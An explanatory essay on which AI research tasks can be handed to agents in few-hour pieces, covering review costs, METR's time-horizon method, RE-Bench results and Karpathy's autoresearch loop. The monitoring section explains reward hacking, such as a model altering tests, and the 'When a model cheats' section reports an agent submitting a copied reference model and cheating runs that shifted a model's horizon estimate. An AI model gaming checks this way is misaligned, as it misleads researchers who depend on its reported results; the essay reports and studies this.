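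Very short pieces often fail the condition too. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review an AI solution. At that rate, a five-minute fix would leave 1.5 minutes for the instructions, even if the agent always succeeded. However, easier issues were usually quicker to review.

Engineers and researchers at Anthropic described similar limits when the company interviewed 53 of them in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). They tended to delegate work that was easy to check or well separated from the rest of the project. One said they probably wouldn't delegate a task that took less than ten minutes. Another blamed the "cold start problem". The model started without much of what they knew about their team's code, and doing the work themselves was quicker than explaining it.

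Checking can limit the time saved even when the agent works very fast. OpenAI's announcement of *GDPval* (2025), its test of AI on professional tasks, said that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*, the estimated speed-up with GPT-5 was 1.12 to 1.39 times for an expert who reviews the model's output and redoes the task if the output isn't good enough. Lijo calculates that the review time alone would have capped the speed-up at 3.6 times, however good the output.

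Automatic tests can shorten human review, but they don't always replace it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests and would have rejected many of them.

Checking AI drafts less saves time but can let errors through. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other trusts it and finishes in six, leaving both errors for someone else to find. In a small experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting model made mistakes a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

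The calculation should also include errors that the check misses. Lijo divides the time saved per task by the extra errors per task, which gives the time lost per error at which delegation stops saving time overall. Delegating the overlapping-documents task saves the researcher 123 minutes on average. If three more data sets in every hundred reach the experiment with test passages still in them, delegation saves time only when each of these errors wastes less than 4,100 minutes, or about 68 hours. Such a leak could make sparse attention look better than it is, and a team that spent two weeks scaling it up would lose more than 68 hours.

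## Which research tasks can be handed over in few-hour pieces, and which cannot?

The time it takes to write instructions for a piece of research and check the result differs greatly from task to task. A researcher can get a rough idea of it by asking five things before she delegates a piece:

1. Can she specify the task in writing, so that a stranger could tell when it was finished?
2. Can she or a program check the result cheaply?
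3. Does feedback arrive within minutes or hours?
4. Can someone do the task well with little project context, meaning knowledge of the project beyond the written instructions?
5. Would a mistake waste little computing power?

Some results are quick to check but slow to produce. Comparing two final test scores takes a second, but if each score requires a week of training, an agent working on a four-hour piece won't see them before its time is up.

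Computing power can also cost far more than the researcher's time. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and an engineer $200. A failed six-hour run on eight chips wastes about $100, or half an hour of the engineer's time. A day on 20,000 chips costs $960,000. An agent that replaced the engineer on an eight-hour night shift would save $1,600. If it ruined one day of training that she would have rescued, the loss would cancel the savings from 600 nights.

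Cheap, quick checks can make up for vague instructions, because the agent can try again.

### Software tasks that an agent can check for itself

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt put agents' time horizon at a month or more for a particular class of work. He calls software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify "ES", and ES tasks that also need no new ideas "ESNI".

The sparse-attention project contains a task of this kind. Suppose the researcher has a slow program that computes the attention correctly and wants a fast one. An agent can write a candidate, run both programs on the same random numbers, and check that the outputs agree up to rounding. It can also set the window to the full length of the document, so that sparse attention drops no pairs and its output must match ordinary attention. If the outputs differ, the agent looks for the bug, and if they agree but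 the new program is still slow, it tries another design. It can repeat this process hundreds of times without asking anyone.

Checks that are easy to run let the agent fix its mistakes as it works. They also help the company that trains the model, which can reward the model for passing tests and use test scores to compare training methods. Greenblatt writes that he had not properly accounted for these two advantages together.

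Some tasks are easy to check only during training. A company that has already run an experiment can reward a model for predicting the outcome, but an agent predicting the outcome of a new experiment can't check its answer without running it. Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more between ES tasks and tasks like this than between tasks like this and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

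He estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on ESNI tasks than on METR's tests, though he had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, he thinks it is two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on ESNI tasks than on ordinary company tasks. The size of this gap is uncertain because the estimates rest on one person's judgement and partly on projects whose details he keeps private. He also thinks the horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter, and expected it to be hours or days at the end of 2026.

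Even the large software projects Greenblatt tried needed some human input. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, metrics and infrastructure, though he could reuse much of it. He then had to remind the agents which metrics mattered, nudge them to keep going and tell them to clean up their code. He expects that 15 minutes of advice every day or so would help a lot, because agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project.

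Some software is hard to improve in small steps, even when tests exist. Greenblatt's examples are programs that depend heavily on clever algorithms and programs whose parts run at the same time on different machines. Someone may have to understand the whole design of such a program before changing any of it.

### Why little AI research falls squarely into the class

Most AI research is not an ESNI task, in Greenblatt's view. At AI companies, it typically requires either expensive experiments to verify a result, or taste and judgement to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret what comes out. Redwood Research lists the parts that do fit:

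- writing optimised versions of experiments or model designs from a precise specification
- building or speeding up well-specified internal tools
- testing prompts and scaffolds, where a good and cheap benchmark exists
- optimising some applications of AI, inside the company or for customers

The same kind of work can sometimes be handed over in few-hour pieces at small scale but not at full scale. An agent can check a faster attention program on one chip in seconds, but checking a change to how thousands of chips share a training run may require a large part of that run. Some changes also affect the result, not just the speed. For example, a run goes faster if machines stop waiting for one another, but some of them then work from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Whether that harms the finished model is a separate research question.

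Greenblatt is not very confident about how much of AI R&D belongs to the class, and he acknowledges that companies may find better ways to use agents on similar work.

### Eleven tasks against the five tests

The table applies the five tests to eleven research tasks. The entries are rough judgements. "Partly" means some pieces of the task pass and others fail.

| Task | Easy to specify | Cheap to check | Quick feedback | Little context | Cheap mistakes |
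|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising low-level code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Launching and restarting runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Writing experiment code | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Monitoring small runs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Generating datasets | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cleaning data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
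| Building evaluations | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Analysing results | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Monitoring a frontier training run | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Choosing the next experiment | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Deciding what to scale up | No | No | No | No | No |

Better evidence could replace these judgements. Epoch AI's newsletter post suggests surveying researchers about how much AI helps them with each task, and sorting a company's usage logs by use, such as writing experiment code or deciding which experiment to run next.

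A short list of properties may not be enough to predict where agents do well. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* uses METR's records of agents at work to try to explain why they are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. The author tested several hypotheses and found little or no support for any of them. He or she mostly blames the method and the data, but still takes the result as moderate evidence that simple, measurable properties don't describe the pattern well.

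In one informal trial, AI models also made a mistake that the five tests would not predict. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher describes asking AI models to re-implement one of the researcher's old papers. The original program, about 500 lines long, evolves three-dimensional shapes and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score how well each shape fits a word such as "elephant". The models made mistakes in downloading and using CLIP, although that step is easy to specify and check. They also followed false leads when debugging and made unfounded assumptions to get round a failure. The researcher expected all these problems to be solved within a year.

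The entries may also change as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Experiment code and launches

An agent can immediately try out experiment code on a tiny model, so feedback comes quickly and mistakes do little damage. Silent errors are harder to catch. Suppose the agent places the 500-token window one position too far along, so that the model can see the token it is supposed to predict. The program runs, and the loss falls sharply. A simple test would expose the error by changing one token in a document and checking that the model's predictions for that token and all earlier ones stay the same. But somebody has to think of that test, and no test of the program will show that the experiment lacks a proper control.

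Launching a run is more routine. The researcher fills in a configuration file and can tell within minutes whether the run is making progress. SkillsMP, a website that offers instruction files for AI agents, has files for launching and monitoring runs with prime-rl, Prime Intellect's software for training models. The launch instructions cover the commands, the settings, and the choice between one machine and a cluster.

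Restarting a run needs more care because the run will continue without an error message even if an agent loads the wrong saved copy of the model or starts the data again from the first document. The agent can catch most such mistakes by comparing the step count, the position in the data and the loss just before and just after the restart. On a small run, an undetected mistake wastes a few hours on a few chips.

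### Cleaning and generating data

Some data cleaning is routine and passes all five tests. Documents arrive with broken characters, leftover web code, missing fields or text that stops halfway through a word, and thousands of them may be exact copies. The researcher can write a rule for each fault, an agent can turn the rules into a program, and a second program can count the remaining faults.

A worker with only a cleaning rule would not know what to exclude from the data, because that depends on the purpose of the experiment. The legal contracts among the long documents in the sparse-attention project share many clauses but are not exact copies, so the researcher has to decide how similar two contracts must be before she removes one. If she keeps them all, the model may learn to recite standard clauses, but if she removes too many, it will see few of the long documents that the experiment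 is about.

A filter can also do damage that its accuracy figures don't show. Suppose 1% of a million documents are bad, and an agent writes a filter that removes 95% of the bad documents and 2% of the good ones. It removes 9,500 bad documents and 19,800 good ones, so about two-thirds of what it removes is good. Losing 2% of the good data may not matter if the losses are random, but if most of them are long documents with tables, a model trained on the remaining data could be noticeably worse at those. The researcher could check by reading a sample of the removed documents, but at a minute each, 200 documents would take her more than three hours.

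Only training can show whether an exclusion helped. The researcher could train two small models, one with the contracts and one without, and compare them. That doubles the computation the experiment needs, and the result might differ for a larger model. Redwood Research says collecting and processing data may or may not be an ESNI task.

An agent can still do most of the work. It can group the documents by type, try several thresholds, and report how many documents of each type each threshold would remove, with examples. The researcher then chooses a threshold, and the agent applies it to the whole collection.

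Chan and colleagues write that data made by AI systems is becoming more important in AI R&D. If an agent produces 10,000 arithmetic problems, a program can check every answer, but no program can easily check whether invented conversations resemble real ones.

A related job is building environments for reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good attempts. An environment consists of a task, the tools for doing it and the program that gives the reward. An agent can check that a correct solution earns the reward and that an empty one doesn't, but it's harder to establish that no shortcut earns it. Greenblatt considers environments a borderline case for his class because they aren't very easy to verify, and because it's unclear how much it would harm a company if a fair share of them were badly flawed.

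### Watching a training run

Ordinary software already does the simplest part of monitoring, without a language model. METR's *Runbook*, a manual for the system that runs its evaluations, describes two alarms with fixed thresholds. One goes off when processor throttling stays at 60% or more for ten minutes, and the other when at least 50 requests to a model fail permanently because of timeouts within five minutes. Each alarm identifies the batch of evaluations and its owner.

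METR also counts every failed attempt that the system will retry. This count rises while the trouble is still going on, but it doesn't show why the attempts failed. The software sorts requests by error text only after they have used up all their retries, so the cause isn't visible until then. An agent could read the logs earlier, form a guess about the cause and test it.

The prime-rl instructions show how a team might hand monitoring to an agent. The agent checks the run once an hour unless the researcher chooses another interval. Each time, it adds an entry to a status file, which it must never overwrite. The entry records the current step, whether the run is healthy, degraded or down, and measures of progress and stability, such as the average reward and recent test scores. An agent with no memory of the previous hour can read the file and take over. The instructions on SkillsMP are evidence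 that people delegate monitoring, but they don't show that agents do it well.

Hourly checks suit small runs. If a run crashes at a random moment, its chips sit idle for half an hour on average before the agent checks. At $2 per chip-hour, that wastes $8 on a run using eight chips and $20,000 on one using 20,000. Large runs therefore need automatic crash alarms, whoever handles the crashes.

Other signals are ambiguous even to an expert. In RL, the average reward should rise as the model learns, but it also rises under reward hacking, when the model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might learn to alter the tests. According to the documentation for rlwatch, a small monitoring tool, a steady drift in the average reward can mean either learning or reward hacking. The documentation also describes rewards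 separating into two clusters, one from normal attempts and one from the hack, which can happen while the average and the spread both look fine.

Somebody therefore has to read samples of the model's attempts. An agent can do a lot of this reading, because each sample is short and the agent has a specific question to answer, which is whether the model solved the problem or got around it. The answer is less clear when the model has found an unexpected method that is arguably legitimate.

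Developers are also building tools that respond to such signals during a run. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI software, has built diagnostics into TRL, its library for training language models. Microsoft says this allows closed-loop control, in which software measures a run and acts on the measurements. Stopping a run automatically is sensible when a machine has failed, but an automatic stop triggered by a drifting reward could end a run that was going well.

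The same difficulty arises with a jump in the loss. Suppose it happens during a run on 20,000 chips, three hours after the last saved copy of the model. Going back to that copy means repeating three hours of training, which costs $120,000. The engineer could instead wait an hour to see whether the loss comes down by itself. If it does, she has no work to repeat, but if it doesn't, she has to repeat four hours, which costs $160,000. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of recovery is above 25%.

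A program can do that calculation, but it needs an estimate of the chance that the run will recover. The estimate depends on experience of similar jumps in similar runs, and there are few at this scale. The calculation also assumes that a run that recovers has suffered no lasting harm, which may be hard to tell for days. In a small run, an agent could copy the run, try both options for a few dollars and keep the better one.

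Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research, and counts writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training as engineering. That label fits well when overseeing means handling restarts and failed machines. Deciding whether a jump in the loss matters is more like research, because it requires judgement about a situation that may be new. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how well AI systems help with any of this work.

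### Evaluations and the analysis of results

An evaluation is largely a program, which an agent can write. For software projects, Greenblatt suggests having several AI systems write tests separately, so that one system's mistake doesn't cause the project to fail. This works when a specification or an existing program determines the right answer.

A test of how well a model understands long documents has nothing equivalent. Suppose an agent writes a thousand questions about long reports, and most of the answers happen to be in the last paragraph. A model that looks back only 500 tokens would score almost as well as one that reads everything, so sparse attention would not seem to reduce accuracy. The questions might pass every automatic check. A researcher would notice the problem if she tried the test on a model that sees only the last page. Writing a flawed evaluation wastes little computing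 power, but every later experiment that relies on it may go wrong.

In analyzing results, the mechanical work is again easier to delegate than the interpretation. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems already help to draw charts and identify patterns across runs. A researcher can check a chart against its underlying numbers, but she has no similarly quick way to check an explanation of why the scores fell.

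Some results also have to be judged by eye. In the test with the evolved shapes, the models had trouble assessing their own output visually. An agent that can't tell whether a shape looks like an elephant gets no feedback from running the program, even if it runs quickly.

### Choosing experiments and deciding what to scale up

The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Greenblatt found something similar in 2026 when he set agents to improve a piece of AI R&D that was already well optimised. He found that the agents were mostly held back by weak ideas, poor choices about which to pursue, and poor division of time among them. The agents spent most of their time on small adjustments.

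A possible reason, according to Greenblatt of Redwood Research, is that taste comes mainly from pretraining (the first stage of training, on very large amounts of text) or from RL in the relevant subject, and doesn't carry over well between subjects. He estimates that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If he is right, taste in AI research will lag behind coding unless companies find a way to train it directly.

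There is some evidence that developers can train AI systems to judge research ideas. In 2025, Wen and colleagues tested whether AI systems could predict which of two ideas would perform better on benchmarks. Chan and colleagues, who call this an early experiment, report that the systems could, in some cases better than human experts. Such comparisons are suitable for training because papers and company records contain many with known outcomes.

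Even an imperfect predictor could save computing power. Suppose a team has eight ideas and a predictor that picks the better of any two 70% of the time. The team pairs off the ideas, drops the one the predictor ranks lower in each pair, and runs experiments only on the remaining four. This halves the computing needed, and the best idea has a 70% chance of being kept, compared with 50% if the team had dropped four at random. If the team instead used the predictor to narrow the eight ideas to one over three rounds, the best idea would be chosen only 34% of the time. A predictor this accurate is useful for making a shortlist but can't replace the experiments.

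Comparing two ideas is also a narrow part of research taste. Someone has already thought of both ideas and described them, and the one that does better on the benchmark counts as better. A researcher choosing the next experiment has to come up with the candidates herself, and judge whether the benchmark measures anything important and how much computing power the answer is worth. Sometimes the most useful experiment is one she expects to fail, because the failure would rule out an explanation.

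Greenblatt thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend heavily on new ideas. In that kind of research, people could supply the ideas and some of the taste while agents carried out large parts of the projects.

Deciding what to scale up is harder to divide this way. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, or may interfere with other changes planned for the same run. An agent can collect the small-scale results, extrapolate the curves and list the risks, but the team won't know whether it chose well until after the large run. Greenblatt argues that using expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human experts amounts to matching their taste, which he thought was at least several years away at the rate of progress he saw.

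METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Training a model to make decisions about scale would also be harder than training it to compare ideas on benchmarks. A company does only a few of its largest runs each year, so it has few outcomes to learn from, and it rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

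## How reliably do AI systems complete research tasks of a few hours?

Research engineering is easier to test than decisions about what to scale up, because a program can score the results of many of its tasks. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR built seven such tasks, each a small piece of machine-learning work, to compare AI agents with human experts. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Experts and agents each received a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six high-end graphics chips, and a way to score their progress.

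### Two hours, eight hours and 32 hours

In one environment, participants have to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. They rewrite the code, time it and try another design. OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who attempted the task.

Across the seven environments, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per environment. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR took the best score from several separate attempts, so the 32-hour human score is the best of four people's eight-hour attempts.

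Nathan Labenz, who interviewed METR's Neev Parikh for The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D*, says people need a while to understand a task and accomplish little in the first two hours, but then keep making progress. He says the agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops.

Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero. The agents did well because they submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and occasionally one was very good. If only one half-hour attempt in 20 produces a good solution, an agent that makes 16 attempts in eight hours has a 56% chance of finding at least one. In RE-Bench, the score shows which attempt that was. A researcher who delegated a task with no such score would have to work out for herself which of the 16 answers to trust.

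The tasks were hard for people too. After eight hours, 18% of the experts' attempts scored zero, and only 24% matched or beat METR's strong solutions. But Wijk and colleagues point out that the environments are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback.

Both models are now long out of date, but the pattern has persisted. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in July 2026 METR proposed a new measure based on it, the budget up to which an agent is better value than a person. Agents still tended to fall behind people as budgets grew.

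### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score for a faster kernel doesn't show how long a task an agent can complete. To measure that, METR combined RE-Bench with two other sets of tasks, mostly in software. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* starts with people and then turns to the agent:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. Where several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, so successes in two hours and eight hours count as four hours.
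2. The agent attempts the tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds at each.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

On this curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are *(h/t)^β*, where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

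*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, from The Decoder, gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. The odds of success are 1 at the first length and 4 at the second, which is 10.7 times shorter, so 10.7^β = 4 and *β* is about 0.58. For a one-hour task, the odds are (289/60)^0.58, or about 2.5, so the model would have a 71% chance of success despite its 50% horizon of nearly five hours.

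### The horizons of recent models

METR's figures rose quickly between late 2025 and spring 2026, and their uncertainty also grew. The table combines values from METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last row gives METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's range |
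|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | upper limit above 20 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at the edge of what METR could measure |

METR estimated the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about three hours, which is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon.

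In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a new set of METR measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and a week is too rough a value to calculate with, so the examples below use Mythos Preview.

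### How short should a delegated piece be?

A researcher who delegates tasks to an AI system needs to know how many it will get wrong. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% does not measure reliable performance at all. But where failures are easy to spot, as they are when the system removes test documents from her data, even one success in five would save her time.

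We can use the curve for Mythos Preview to estimate how much of her time different piece lengths would take. Suppose she divides a month of work (160 hours) into equal pieces. She spends 15 minutes per piece on the instructions and the check, always notices a failure, and redoes the failed pieces herself. The 15 minutes is an invented figure, and the success rates assume a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours.

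| Length of each piece | Chance of success | Number of pieces | Hours redoing failures | Hours instructing and checking | Her total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 64% | 20 | 58 | 5 | 63 |
| 4 hours | 76% | 40 | 39 | 10 | 49 |
| 2 hours | 85% | 80 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 hour | 91% | 160 | 15 | 40 | 55 |

She spends the least time overall with two-hour pieces. With shorter pieces, she spends more extra time on instructions and checks than she saves on repairs. If each piece took her 30 minutes to specify and check, four-hour pieces would be best. Pieces of a few hours are therefore a sensible size for a model like this, even though its 50% horizon is much longer.

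The table is based on the assumption that her work resembles METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded 46% of the time in October 2026 on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. At that rate, two-hour pieces would take her about 106 hours instead of 44.

### From 50% to 99%

Some work can't tolerate frequent failures, such as restarting a large training run at night while nobody is watching. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, extended METR's curve to estimate the length of task an agent could do with 99% reliability. The best model in METR's original paper had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four, and the horizon was a quarter as long. Raising it from 50% to 99% multiplies the odds by 99, so Ho divided the hour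 by roughly 100 and got less than a minute.

The same calculation gives about four minutes for Mythos Preview and seven seconds for Opus 4.5. Seven seconds is hard to believe for a model that often completes tasks of several hours. The curve for Opus 4.5 falls so gently between its two horizons that extending it to 99% gives a far shorter time.

METR considers estimates at such high success rates unreliable because it has too little good data there. Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A system that succeeded at 99% of those tasks would fail at about two of them, so a faulty test for one task or a single lucky success could change the estimate considerably.

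Fithian also doubts METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. When Fithian estimated the relation from the data instead, difficulty hardly changed between two minutes and 30 minutes, though it rose almost steadily elsewhere. AI developers can therefore raise the horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

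Where the curve is flat, a tiny change in the success rate can mean a large change in the horizon's length. Ho's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and Opus 4.5's of 27 minutes both lie in this region. Extending the curve from such points adds a source of error beyond the shortage of data.

The flat region also matters for dividing up work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of both half-hour and two-minute tasks. If someone cut a half-hour task into 15 two-minute pieces and checked none of them, all 15 would succeed only 21% of the time. This example may be too pessimistic, since METR's two-minute tasks are separate problems and a two-minute piece of a longer task may be easier. But making the pieces very short won't necessarily make an agent much more reliable.

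People don't reach 99% either, but Ho attributes many of the failures by METR's paid participants to causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions and a payment scheme that rewarded people for giving up early. Some participants also lacked the right expertise. The participants' failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a research team would expect a colleague to be.

### Too few long tasks

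METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model usually fails, and METR no longer has enough of them. METR (2026) says that most tasks used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less. If a model solves nearly all tasks of up to eight hours, horizons of 10 hours and 50 hours can fit its results almost equally well.

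METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. The estimate's range runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." Lee says the result leaves open whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical accident.

The choice of tasks also affects estimates for models well within the measurable range. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

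METR's shortage of long tasks affects estimates of the 80% horizon less than estimates of the 50% horizon. Marcus notes that a model can exceed the graph's range at 50% success and still be well within it at 80%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of three hours falls where METR had many tasks, while its 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" is at the edge of the range. The 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to anyone planning to delegate tasks of a few hours, and it is also better measured.

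*Against the METR graph* (Witkin) criticises METR for basing its human times on a very small and biased sample of people from its own circles. If those people were unusually fast or slow, all the horizons would be off by a similar factor. That would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether an agent can do a four-hour job, but less to someone comparing two models, because METR uses the same human times for both.

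### When a model cheats

Even with a large set of long tasks, it would still be unclear what counts as a success. In one RE-Bench environment, participants had to shorten the time needed to train a model that met certain criteria. One agent skipped the training and handed in a modified copy of the finished reference model, which met the criteria with no training time. Parikh called the trick cheeky and said nobody at METR had prompted the agent to try anything like it.

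Cheating changed the main result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures lowers the estimate, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out usually gives a value in between.

The best way to count runs in which the AI system cheated depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher who delegates a task would count them as failures, because a copied model is useless to her. Someone worried about how capable the system is might hesitate to do that, since it may have been able to solve the task honestly but found an easier route. Excluding these runs avoids deciding whether they are failures, but it removes more runs from some tasks than from others, so the remaining set may be easier or harder than the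 full one.

Cheating also means that delegation takes more of a researcher's time than you would expect from the success rate alone, because she has to read how the agent got its result even when the result passes her automatic check.

### What these tasks leave out of research

METR has been open about how its tasks differ from real work. Witkin quotes its own list, and several of the differences bear directly on AI research:

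- A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the answer and leaves less room for value judgements.
- The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Very few tasks punish a single mistake heavily.

In the sparse-attention project, the researcher shares chips with other teams, and a careless launch can use up her allowance for the week. She may also have to agree with colleagues on which version of the model to alter. An agent could have a long horizon on METR's tasks without having faced either problem. Lee adds that people at work don't always know which task needs doing, and that they may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

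Horizons can also differ widely between kinds of work. In 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, the leading system completed a little over 40% of OSWorld, a test of simple computer jobs. People completed about 73%, in a median time of under two minutes. Ho also cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that the method would have given the chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, though they could do nothing but play chess. The OSWorld figures are old, but a long horizon in software still doesn't guarantee one in research.

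AI may also be improving unusually fast at software and mathematics. Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up and found them mainly in these two subjects. Companies have deliberately trained AI systems for them, and programs can check the answers. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks for a similar reason, because a machine has to be able to judge whether the AI succeeded.

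METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that no program can score. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the proposals useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

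The first result is more relevant to AI research, because evaluation design is part of METR's daily work. It would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same staff would have found useful, since experts reject many of one another's ideas too. The result fits the decomposition argument's assumption that people choose what is worth measuring and agents write the test program.

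## What do agents achieve when they run experiments against a score?

In a scored experiment loop, an agent changes some code, runs it, reads a numerical score, and keeps or discards the change. Once a person has chosen a measure that a program can compute, the agent can repeat this cycle without asking anyone. Each cycle is short and has its own check, so agents that are reliable for only a few hours should do well here if they do well anywhere in AI research.

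### Karpathy's overnight experiments

In *autoresearch* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who is now an independent researcher, has an agent improve a small language model using a single graphics chip. The setup has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and nobody changes it. The agent edits only the second, the training program, which contains the model's design and all its settings. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the human writes and revises.

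According to VibeCodeHQ's summary of those instructions, the agent first runs the unmodified program to get a baseline. Then it repeats this cycle:

1. It makes a single change to the training program and saves the new version.
2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads the score, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Lower is better.
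4. If the score has improved, the new version becomes the starting point. If not, the agent goes back to the old one.

Every experiment trains for the same five minutes, so even very different changes can be compared. A larger model may learn more from each step, but it completes fewer steps in that time. At this pace the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. However, the results apply only to one kind of chip.

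*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent Karpathy ran for two days tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped, a success rate of about 3%. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two of the agent's findings, a missing scaling factor in the attention operation and a set of parameters without regularisation (a penalty on extreme values). Both look more like oversights in Karpathy's code than new ideas.

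Some of the 20 could have been luck. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the scores varied only at random, a loop that keeps every new best score would still have kept about six. A better test is whether the changes work on a model the agent did not tune. The agent tuned a 12-layer model, and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer model. The larger model's time to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

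This model is tiny by the standards of AI companies, and earlier improvements had saved more time than the agent did. nanochat, the project the code comes from, lists a baseline of 3.04 hours in January 2026, and those improvements had cut it by about a third before the agent started. Still, an 11% gain is hard to dismiss when an expert had already tuned the program.

A second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and that it came back with changes to the model's design as well as its settings, some of which helped. The agent ran the experiments, but Karpathy's hint seems to have widened its search.

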